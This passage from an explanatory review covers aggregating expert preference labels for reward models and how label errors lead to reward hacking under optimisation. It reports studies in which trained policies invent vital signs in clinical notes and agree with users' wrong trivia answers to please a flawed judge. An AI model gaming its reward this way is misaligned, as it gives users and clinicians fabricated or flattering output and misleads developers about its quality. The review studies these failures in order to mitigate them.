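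Hosseini and colleagues then trained policies for simulated robots and figures, using four simulated experts who compared pairs of movements. With one reversed expert, the method had a success rate of about 85% at sweeping an object into a hole, while a standard method that weights all experts equally stayed near zero. The gap narrowed when a random expert replaced the reversed one, because random votes contain no information to recover.

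They also replaced signed trust with a Dawid–Skene-style probability that each expert reports the better option. On a walking task with two reliable, two random and one reversed expert, this version reached a score of about 850 and later fell to 700, compared with about 950 for signed trust.

Physicians who are wrong on nearly every comparison must be rare, but physicians with a minority standard are not, and inverting their votes could do real harm. Suppose a developer asks four physicians which answer is better presented, and three prefer brevity while the fourth prefers full explanations. The method would give the fourth physician negative trust and count each vote for a full explanation as a vote for brevity, whereas majority vote would only outvote this physician.

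### Two kinds of mistake in a joint model

Estimating rewards and worker reliability together goes back at least to Crowd-BT, a 2013 method for ranking a fixed list of items. As Hosseini and colleagues describe it, worker k reports the better item with probability q_k, so

P(worker k prefers A) = q_k × sigmoid(gap) + (1 − q_k) × sigmoid(−gap)

where the gap is r(A) − r(B). A 2026 paper by Shejole and colleagues also estimates item rewards and worker competence together, using expectation–maximisation.

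The two formulas model different kinds of mistakes. Suppose A leads by four points. A Crowd-BT worker with q = 0.8 still picks B 21% of the time. An expert with a trust of 0.6 picks B only 8% of the time, and almost never if the gap is wider. Signed trust therefore suits experts who struggle with close calls, while Crowd-BT suits experts who occasionally click the wrong button, however easy the pair. If a careful physician misclicks on an obvious pair, fitting with signed trust will shrink the estimated gap to accommodate the vote, while fitting with Crowd-BT can treat the vote as a slip.

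Both formulas treat an expert as equally reliable on every topic. Hosseini and colleagues describe a method by Czempin and colleagues (2025) that lets an expert's reliability vary with the situation. The method assumes no expert is reversed, and it uses a set of trusted comparisons to choose which version of the trained model to keep. For a medical panel, these would be gold items.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, models what annotators know and how well they judge. It adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how closely each vote should be expected to match the annotator's true preference. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods. This could help with errors that panel members share, because a developer could treat the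 whole panel's votes as less reliable on questions its members are likely to misjudge.

### Discounting labels without knowing who gave them

Many preference datasets don't record who voted. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, offer a method, LCPO, that can work without this information. It uses the Crowd-BT formula with the policy's own preferences in place of item scores. If P is the policy's probability for the labelled winner and η is the annotator's reliability, the chance that the label is correct is

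w = ηP / [ηP + (1 − η)(1 − P)]

Training uses w as a soft label and then updates η to the average of w. If the dataset doesn't record who gave each label, all labels share one η.

With η at 0.9, a label that the policy favours at 90% gets a w of 0.99. One that the policy puts at 10% gets 0.50, and one at 2% gets 0.16. While η is above one-half, w is always greater than P, so even a doubtful label pulls the policy towards the labelled winner, though much less than a hard label would. Cao and colleagues say that a low w turns training towards the other answer, but the formula doesn't do that for these values of η.

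LCPO improved all 24 win rates in the main tests, which covered two language models, four training losses and three benchmark scores. The largest gain on the length-controlled score was from 28.5% to 35.5%, for Mistral-7B with DPO. The 35.5% depends heavily on starting η at 0.9. With three other starting values, from 0.55 to 0.99, the score was about 31%, and the Arena-Hard score was no better than with plain DPO. Cao and colleagues prove that η converges to the true reliability from any starting value, but only for an ideally calibrated model.

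The researchers separately tested the use of annotator identities with two artificial annotators. They gave both the same dataset but added errors to one copy. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the annotators' agreement with GPT-4o, which served as the answer key. The experiment tested only these estimates and did not measure how much using identities improves a policy.

Cao and colleagues describe two other losses that discount suspect labels. rDPO corrects for randomly flipped labels but requires the flip rate as an input. Hölder-DPO removes the influence of extreme outliers and doesn't require the flip rate. ROPO alternates between noise-tolerant training and filtering out suspect pairs.

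In robot experiments, Hosseini and colleagues compared their method, signed trust, with RIME and MCP, which handle unreliable comparisons without using the expert's identity. When one expert in four reversed every label, RIME reached roughly half the success rate of signed trust on the sweeping task, and MCP stayed near zero. On a running task, signed trust scored about 800 and the best alternative scored 570. The gaps were smaller when the unreliable expert answered at random. Knowing which expert gave each label seems to help most when one expert repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, although neither RIME nor MCP was designed for an expert who reverses every label.

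### When most of the panel is wrong

None of these experiments used a panel of specialists who share a real blind spot. Only RGPO was trained on preference labels from identified people, and Huang and colleagues don't report results for the domain experts alone. REALM's real labels came from crowd workers and trained raters, and all of Hosseini's experts were simulated. The formulas and simulations still show what each method would do with such a panel.

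RGPO gives its highest weight to unanimous votes, including wrong ones. For the panel of three physicians with a 10% blind spot, this weighting would raise the blind spot's share of the training signal from 10% to 11%. If the Dawid–Skene step also labelled every split pair as a tie, the share would reach 13%.

REALM and LCPO both compare a label with the model's current prediction, so they can treat a pharmacist's correct dissent as a likely error. Suppose the model has learned the panel's shared mistake and gives the wrong dose a 95% chance, and β and η are both 0.9. Under REALM, a vote for the wrong dose keeps 94% of its usual influence on training, while a vote for the right dose keeps 47%. Under LCPO, the estimated chance that the label is correct is 0.99 for the wrong dose and 0.32 for the right one.

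The language model's earlier training may prevent this. In one of REALM's simulations, two of three experts gave the wrong answer to 90% of two-option questions about everyday physics. The largest model scored 26% when trained on the raw labels and 76% with REALM. The two bad experts agreed with each other far more often than with the good one, so a method using only the votes would have favoured them. The model had probably already learned enough physics for its answers to match the good expert's more often. In a similar test with a smaller model, REALM's accuracy fell from 65% to 44% when nine of ten experts were bad. On a specialised dosing question, the starting model may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may have learned the same outdated table as the physicians.

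Signed trust fails completely when most experts are reversed (0% in the table). A blind spot shared by most experts causes a less visible failure. If three of four physicians are wrong only about kidney function, all four still agree on most other questions and receive positive trust. The reward model then learns the majority's wrong answer on kidney questions, and a single trust value per expert can't correct it.

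Hosseini and colleagues suggest using outside information to determine which way the reward should point. If a correctly oriented reward model ranks 90% of gold pairs correctly and a reversed one ranks 10% correctly, a majority vote over five gold pairs would identify the right direction 99% of the time. For a blind spot, those pairs would have to come from the affected kind of question, because the reward already points the right way on other questions.

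## Which label errors survive optimisation against the reward model

Two reward models can make the same number of mistakes on held-out pairs and still produce very different policies. Optimisation favours responses with high scores, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

### Choosing the best of 16 responses

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across responses, and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error of the same size. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 normally distributed values averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages

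1.77 × √2 = 2.50

Quality and error have equal variance, so on average half of this score is quality and half is error. The chosen response therefore has an average true quality of 1.25, compared with 1.77 under a perfect reward model. Independent error reduces the gain from selection, but the chosen response is still much better than a random one.

Now suppose that eight of the 16 responses leave out a caution that the patient needs. The omission lowers true quality by 1. The experts share a taste for short answers, however, so the reward model scores these responses 1 point higher than otherwise identical ones that include the caution. A response with the omission now wins 80% of the time, and the winning score averages 3.15. When such a response wins, 1 point of its score is the undeserved bonus, and its true quality is a further point lower than the rest of the score suggests. The average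 true quality of the chosen response is therefore

3.15 / 2 − 0.80 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.38

The table compares this with a reward model that scores the omission correctly, and shows what happens if the developer removes all the independent error.

| Score for the omission | Independent error | Average true quality of chosen response | Chosen responses with the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 0.98 | 20% |
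| Too high | Yes | 0.38 | 80% |
| Correct | No | 1.48 | 12% |
| Too high | No | 0.72 | 88% |

Hiring more experts reduces the part of the independent error that comes from their slips, so the chosen response is better. It doesn't change the bonus for the omission, because every new expert has the same taste. As the independent error shrinks, the omission becomes more common among the chosen responses, and the quality lost to the shared bias grows from 0.6 to about 0.76 points.

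In this example, the chosen response is still better on average than a random one, which has an average quality of −0.5. But if the omission lowered true quality by more than about 4 points and still received the same bonus, the chosen response would be worse on average.

#### Rare faults under reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling can only choose a fault that appears among the n responses. If 3% of responses have a fault, only 39% of batches of 16 contain one, so the fault can't appear in more than 39% of the chosen responses. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and in the ideal case training then gives each response

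new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the reward model scores the faulty responses 1 point above the others and β is 4, their share grows from 3% to 63%.

### Experiments with noisy labels

Experiments on this problem need a measure of true quality, which is expensive to get from people. In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues introduced a design that simulates it with a large "gold" reward model, which labels pairs of responses in place of human judges. The researchers train a smaller reward model on those labels, then optimise against it and measure how the gold score changes.

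In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the earliest ensemble study in this line, Coste, Anwar and colleagues flipped 25% of the gold model's labels at random to imitate human disagreement. This is fairly heavy noise, since two annotators who each independently mislabel 25% of pairs would agree on 62.5% of them, near the bottom of the 60–75% range that the paper gives for agreement between human annotators.

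Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same 46,000 pairs, changing only the random seed, and used them to pick the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 responses. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell even when they averaged the five models' scores. It didn't fall when they used the lowest of the five scores or subtracted a penalty for disagreement, and with these two methods it ended about 75% higher than with the average single reward model. With clean labels, all three ways of combining the models gained about 30%.

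#### Label noise and the amount of data

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used the same gold model and the same kind of small reward model but varied the labels more widely. They trained on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs, with either no label noise or 25% of labels flipped at random, and repeated each run with four seeds. Each reward model then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The researchers compared the reward model's choice with the gold score as the number of samples increased.

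Reward hacking was more pronounced with noisy labels and more apparent when the reward model had less training data. The paper shows both effects in plots but doesn't give their sizes.

The finding about data is hard to interpret because Khalaf and colleagues define hacking as a true reward that first rises and then falls. In some runs, the true reward fell from the start, and they suggest that a larger dataset may make errors appear earlier. A reward model that does this is worse than one that fits the definition, but it doesn't count as hacking. In a few other runs, the true reward stayed flat or fell at first, and rose only with many samples.

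Noise that flips a quarter of the labels halves the average difference between the votes for the better and the worse answer, so the developer needs about four times as many pairs to estimate a slight preference equally well. With fewer pairs, the reward model is more likely to learn patterns that arose by chance, and optimisation can exploit these as easily as a bias the experts share. More data from the same experts would remove the chance patterns but not the shared bias.

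#### Limiting how hard to optimise

Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer selection rule, which picks a response with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 the rule picks at random, and at very large λ it always picks the highest score. With the right λ, the rule reached the same peak in true reward as best-of-n sampling and then stayed almost flat as the number of samples grew. In runs where the reward model was always misleading, the best λ was 0.

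A separate test used 60,000 responses to one prompt and corrupted the scores of only the best 5%, so that better responses within this group scored lower. From about 50 samples, the softer rule with a tuned λ gave around 10% more true reward than always choosing the top-scoring response. An error confined to so few responses matters because 50 samples include at least one of them 92% of the time.

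This protects against any kind of label error, including shared ones, because it limits how far the policy can exploit a high score. But choosing λ requires true quality scores for a sample of responses. If the developer gets those scores from experts who share the panel's blind spot, the true reward will appear to keep rising and the tuned λ will be too high.

### Penalising disagreement

Pessimistic scoring lowers the reward for responses whose quality is uncertain. One of the rules that Coste and colleagues tested takes the lowest score from several reward models. Another, with λ now the weight of the penalty, is

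score = mean − λ × variance

Suppose three reward models give a faulty answer scores of 5, 5 and 2, and each gives a sound answer 3.5. The faulty answer has the higher mean, 4, so averaging would choose it. Its variance is 2, so subtracting λ times the variance, with a λ of 0.5, lowers its score to 3, and the sound answer wins. If all three models give the faulty answer a 5, the variance is zero, so there is no penalty and the faulty answer wins. Taking the lowest score doesn't help either.

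The penalty works when at least one reward model detects the fault, but only if the others overrate the answer by different amounts or the penalty is large enough. It applies equally whether the minority is correct or mistaken, so if the third score, 2, came from a model that was wrong about a good answer, the penalty would count against that answer.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the spread of scores across models, trained on different data or with different seeds, to detect responses unlike those in the training data, which such a spread can be expected to measure. The five models in the 2023 experiment learned from identical labels, so their scores would differ mainly where the labels left the right score unclear. A consistent mistake in the labels would not produce such differences. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann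 and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues that found this effect. Ensembles in that study still exploited misleading features when all their members agreed on them.

#### Mixed results in later tests

Ono and colleagues compared the variance penalty with ordinary reinforcement learning on summarising posts and following instructions. The table shows how often a larger model, used as a proxy for true preference, favoured the policy's answer over a reference answer.

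| Task and model | Before training | No penalty | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

The penalty helped only on the instruction task, where ordinary training had made the policy worse. It returned the policy to roughly its starting quality. On summaries, where ordinary training improved the policy, the penalty either removed part of the gain or left the policy worse than it was at the start.

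Some of that disadvantage may come from the setup. The ensemble used three smaller reward models to keep their combined size comparable to the single model's, and four of the six results with the penalty come from one training run each. But larger ensemble members did not help with the smallest policy. Pessimism seems worthwhile only when reward hacking would otherwise be severe.

Ono and colleagues' own method uses one reward model and computes the smallest change in its final layer that would turn a response from better than average into worse than average. If that change has size Δ, the method multiplies the response's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the strictness. The method had the highest win rate in five of the six settings, including 60.0% for the smallest policy on summaries. It would probably not catch a mistake that labellers share, because a reward model trained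 on thousands of labels containing that mistake would need a large change to reverse its rating.

#### Disagreement between experts

A developer could also penalise responses on which experts, rather than reward models, are likely to disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines both kinds of disagreement and reports, at best, 93.6% fewer hacking incidents than nine baselines. The tests used simulated decision and control tasks.

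For language models, Fang and colleagues report that their reward model, which predicts a mean and a spread, resisted hacking better during reinforcement learning once they had used threshold labels to fix the scale of the spread. It remained effective with half of those labels. In the jailbreak tests described earlier, scoring responses by the low end of a predicted range also made distributional models safer than a standard one.

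Penalising expert disagreement makes most sense when a dissenting vote is a warning, such as when one physician notices a dangerous dose. When experts merely prefer different styles, the penalty pushes the policy towards responses that nobody objects to, which may be bland.

#### Pessimism without disagreement

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, don't rely on disagreement at all. They let the reward model choose the best of n responses, then train it to lower the scores of its own choices relative to those of reference responses:

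loss = (score of chosen response − score of reference response) + β × preference loss

Here β sets how closely the reward model must still fit the human labels. Best-of-n sampling with the retrained reward model beat the human-written summary 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0%.

This can reduce high scores that the labels don't support. But in a blind spot, the labels support the wrong answer. Lowering that answer's score would raise the preference loss, so the second term tends to preserve the mistake.

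### Choosing which responses experts label

A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), points out that a reward model has to stay reliable on the responses that optimisation will lead to. Developers can't label every response, so it matters which ones they show to experts. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (October 2026), Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues tested several ways of choosing these responses.

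The developer starts with an automatic judge that has some unknown errors. Experts label a small number of responses, the developer uses the labels to correct the judge, and the policy then trains against the corrected judge. The experts usually label responses from the current model. This misses faults that are still rare but that the judge overrates, and training will make those faults common.

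#### Envelope sampling

The alternative, called envelope sampling, first trains a trial copy of the model against the uncorrected judge. The trial copy exploits the judge's errors, so its responses show where they are. The developer draws responses from the trial copy and keeps each with a probability that is higher for responses the copy considers unlikely. If p is a response's probability under the trial copy, the labelling sample follows

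envelope probability ∝ p × w(p)

where the weight w falls as p rises and has an upper limit. Experts label these responses, and the original model, not the trial copy, trains against the corrected judge.

The extra weight on unlikely responses has a theoretical reason. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the loss from training on the corrected judge instead of the truth is at most

(β / 2) × coverage factor × variance of the judge's remaining error

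where the variance is measured over the labelling sample. The coverage factor is the greatest ratio between how often a model might produce a response after training and how often that response appears in the labelling sample. If training could make a response 20 times as common as it is in the sample, the factor is at least 20. Envelope sampling gives the smallest worst-case factor, provided that the judge, before and after correction, is within a set distance of the truth. The researchers say that developers typically can't verify this.

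#### Invented vital signs

In the first test, a small language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. The judge rewarded notes for completeness, which included listing vital signs, so it overrated notes with invented readings. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three other readings. The judge gave it full marks.

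The researchers took eight labelled notes from either the original model or the envelope and had another language model rewrite the judge's rubric. The table gives the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three runs.

| | Untrained model | Labels on original model's notes | Labels on envelope notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with at least three invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
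| Quality according to the reference | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Completeness according to the original judge | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

The quality gap between the last two columns is 0.095, with a 95% interval of 0.049 to 0.150. The labels on the original model's notes left the policy free to invent vital signs, and its quality fell below that of the untrained model. The envelope labels prevented this, but the policy trained with them was hardly better than the untrained model.

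Eight ordinary notes were not enough because they were unlikely to include one with at least three invented vital signs. If 1.6% of notes have this fault, a random sample of eight has roughly a 12% chance of including one. In a control run, training against the uncorrected judge raised the share to 23%, which would raise the chance to roughly 88%. Rubrics based on the original model's notes reduced or capped a note's score for invented vital signs, while those based on envelope notes set it to zero.

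The "expert" labels came from a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, because physician review of thousands of notes was not practical. The same model also measured the results. The test therefore shows that better-placed labels transfer that model's judgment more effectively, but it does not show that physicians would prefer the notes.

#### Agreeing with a mistaken user

The second test used 58 trivia questions, each with a user message suggesting a wrong answer. The policy's error rate was 3.1% before optimisation. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimising against it at β = 4 raised the error rate to 37.7%. Labelling 256 draws from the original model only reduced the error rate after optimisation to 33.5%, while labelling 256 envelope draws reduced it to 2.1%.

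Wrong answers made up half of the envelope sample but only 3% of the original model's answers. Labelling every right and wrong answer at least once took an average of 450 draws from the envelope and over 14,000 from the original model. The correct answers were known in this test, so it doesn't depend on a language model to classify answers as right or wrong.

#### A simpler alternative

A developer could skip the weighting and label the trial copy's responses directly. With this method, the error rate on the trivia questions was 4.8% after 256 draws, not far from the envelope's 2.1%. After 64 training updates on the clinical task, severe inventions appeared in one of 192 notes, compared with four for the envelope and 29 for labels on the original model's notes.

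The weighting mattered in a simulation where the judge overrated four bad responses by different amounts. The trial copy concentrated on the most overrated one, so labelling the trial copy's responses corrected that error but left most of the damage from the other three. Envelope labels removed nearly all of that damage. A developer with little time could label the trial copy's responses first and repeat after each correction, but every round needs new labels and another training run.

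Both approaches assume that the experts' labels are correct. In the dosing example, a trial copy would produce many confident answers that ignore kidney function, and physicians with the blind spot would approve them. Better sampling would still help a developer with access to a pharmacist, because the pharmacist would see many of the faulty answers.

### The four treatments against each kind of error

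Majority vote, a reliability model, adjudication and soft labels are four ways to turn a panel's votes into training data for a reward model. None of the experiments described so far trained reward models on the same votes in all four ways and then compared reward hacking in the resulting policies. Some measured results are relevant to parts of the question, and the rest of the answer is inference.

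Suppose the cautious answer is better on a set of dosing pairs. Unbiased physicians pick it 90% of the time and err independently, while biased physicians always pick the confident answer. A senior reviewer sees only split votes and is right on 95% of them. For a first idea of what to expect, the table gives the average label for the cautious answer under these assumptions, where 1 is ideal.

| Treatment | Slips only | One of three biased | Two of three biased | All three biased |
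|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels, raw vote shares | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability model | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Review of split votes | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0 |

The reliability figures assume that the model ignores a single biased physician and follows two who agree. If the bias affects only a small share of the physician's work, a model that estimates one accuracy per expert may barely lower its estimate for that physician, in which case reliability drops from 0.90 to the majority's 0.81.

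When the average label falls below 0.5, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher, and optimisation makes the policy give that answer more often. When the average is above 0.5, its distance from 0.5 still matters. If a Bradley–Terry model fits these averages exactly, the training formula given earlier raises the odds to the power β. If the policy starts out giving cautious and confident answers equally often and β is 4, soft labels with one biased physician leave 16% of answers wrong, while majority vote leaves 0.3%. With two biased physicians, soft labels leave 97% wrong.

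#### Random slips

Experiments with simulated judges have directly measured the harm from random labelling errors. Khalaf and colleagues found more reward hacking when labels were flipped, and Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic scoring could prevent reward hacking. Neither study had several votes per pair, so we can't use their results to rank the four treatments.

All four treatments would probably work if the developer has enough pairs, because each leaves the right answer ahead on average. Voting and review give cleaner labels. Soft labels record when a vote was close, which may stop the reward model from becoming too confident in a result that was due to chance. If money is limited, deciding whether to buy a third vote on old pairs or a first vote on new ones may matter more than which treatment the developer chooses.

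#### One unreliable expert

The evidence here is strongest for reliability models, because signed trust still worked with one reversed expert in four in simulations by Hosseini and colleagues. Huang and colleagues found gains on real preference data, but they were in benchmark scores, not in resistance to reward hacking.

Majority vote should also prevent most of the damage if the other experts are competent. Adjudication would probably do better still, but in the example above 99% of the affected pairs would need a senior reviewer. Raw soft labels are the weakest choice because the unreliable expert contributes a third of every target.

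#### A shared blind spot

No experiment has measured how an expert panel's real blind spot affects an optimised policy. The trivia test is the closest substitute, and it shows how quickly a consistent error can spread, but that error came from an automatic judge instructed to reward agreement.

As the last column of the table shows, none of the four treatments helps when all the experts make the same mistake. The developer would still have to send some unanimous pairs to a reviewer with different knowledge.

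The envelope results suggest that a developer could find those pairs by training a trial policy on the panel's labels and sending its highest-scoring answers to the outside reviewer, instead of auditing the original dataset at random. Any blind spot the policy has learned to exploit should show up often in those answers. Nobody has tested this with human experts.

#### Conflicting standards

When two physicians prefer a brief answer and the third prefers a full one, only soft labels record the disagreement, and even then the policy may not reflect it.

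A soft label of 0.67 gives the brief answer 2-to-1 odds in the reward model. If the policy starts with equal numbers of brief and full answers, training at β = 1 would produce 67% brief answers, matching the label. At β = 4, the odds become 16 to 1, and 94% of the answers are brief. Optimisation can therefore erase a disagreement that the labels preserved. To keep both styles, the developer has to make the choice depend on something in the prompt, such as whether the user is a physician or a patient, and collect labels for each case separately.
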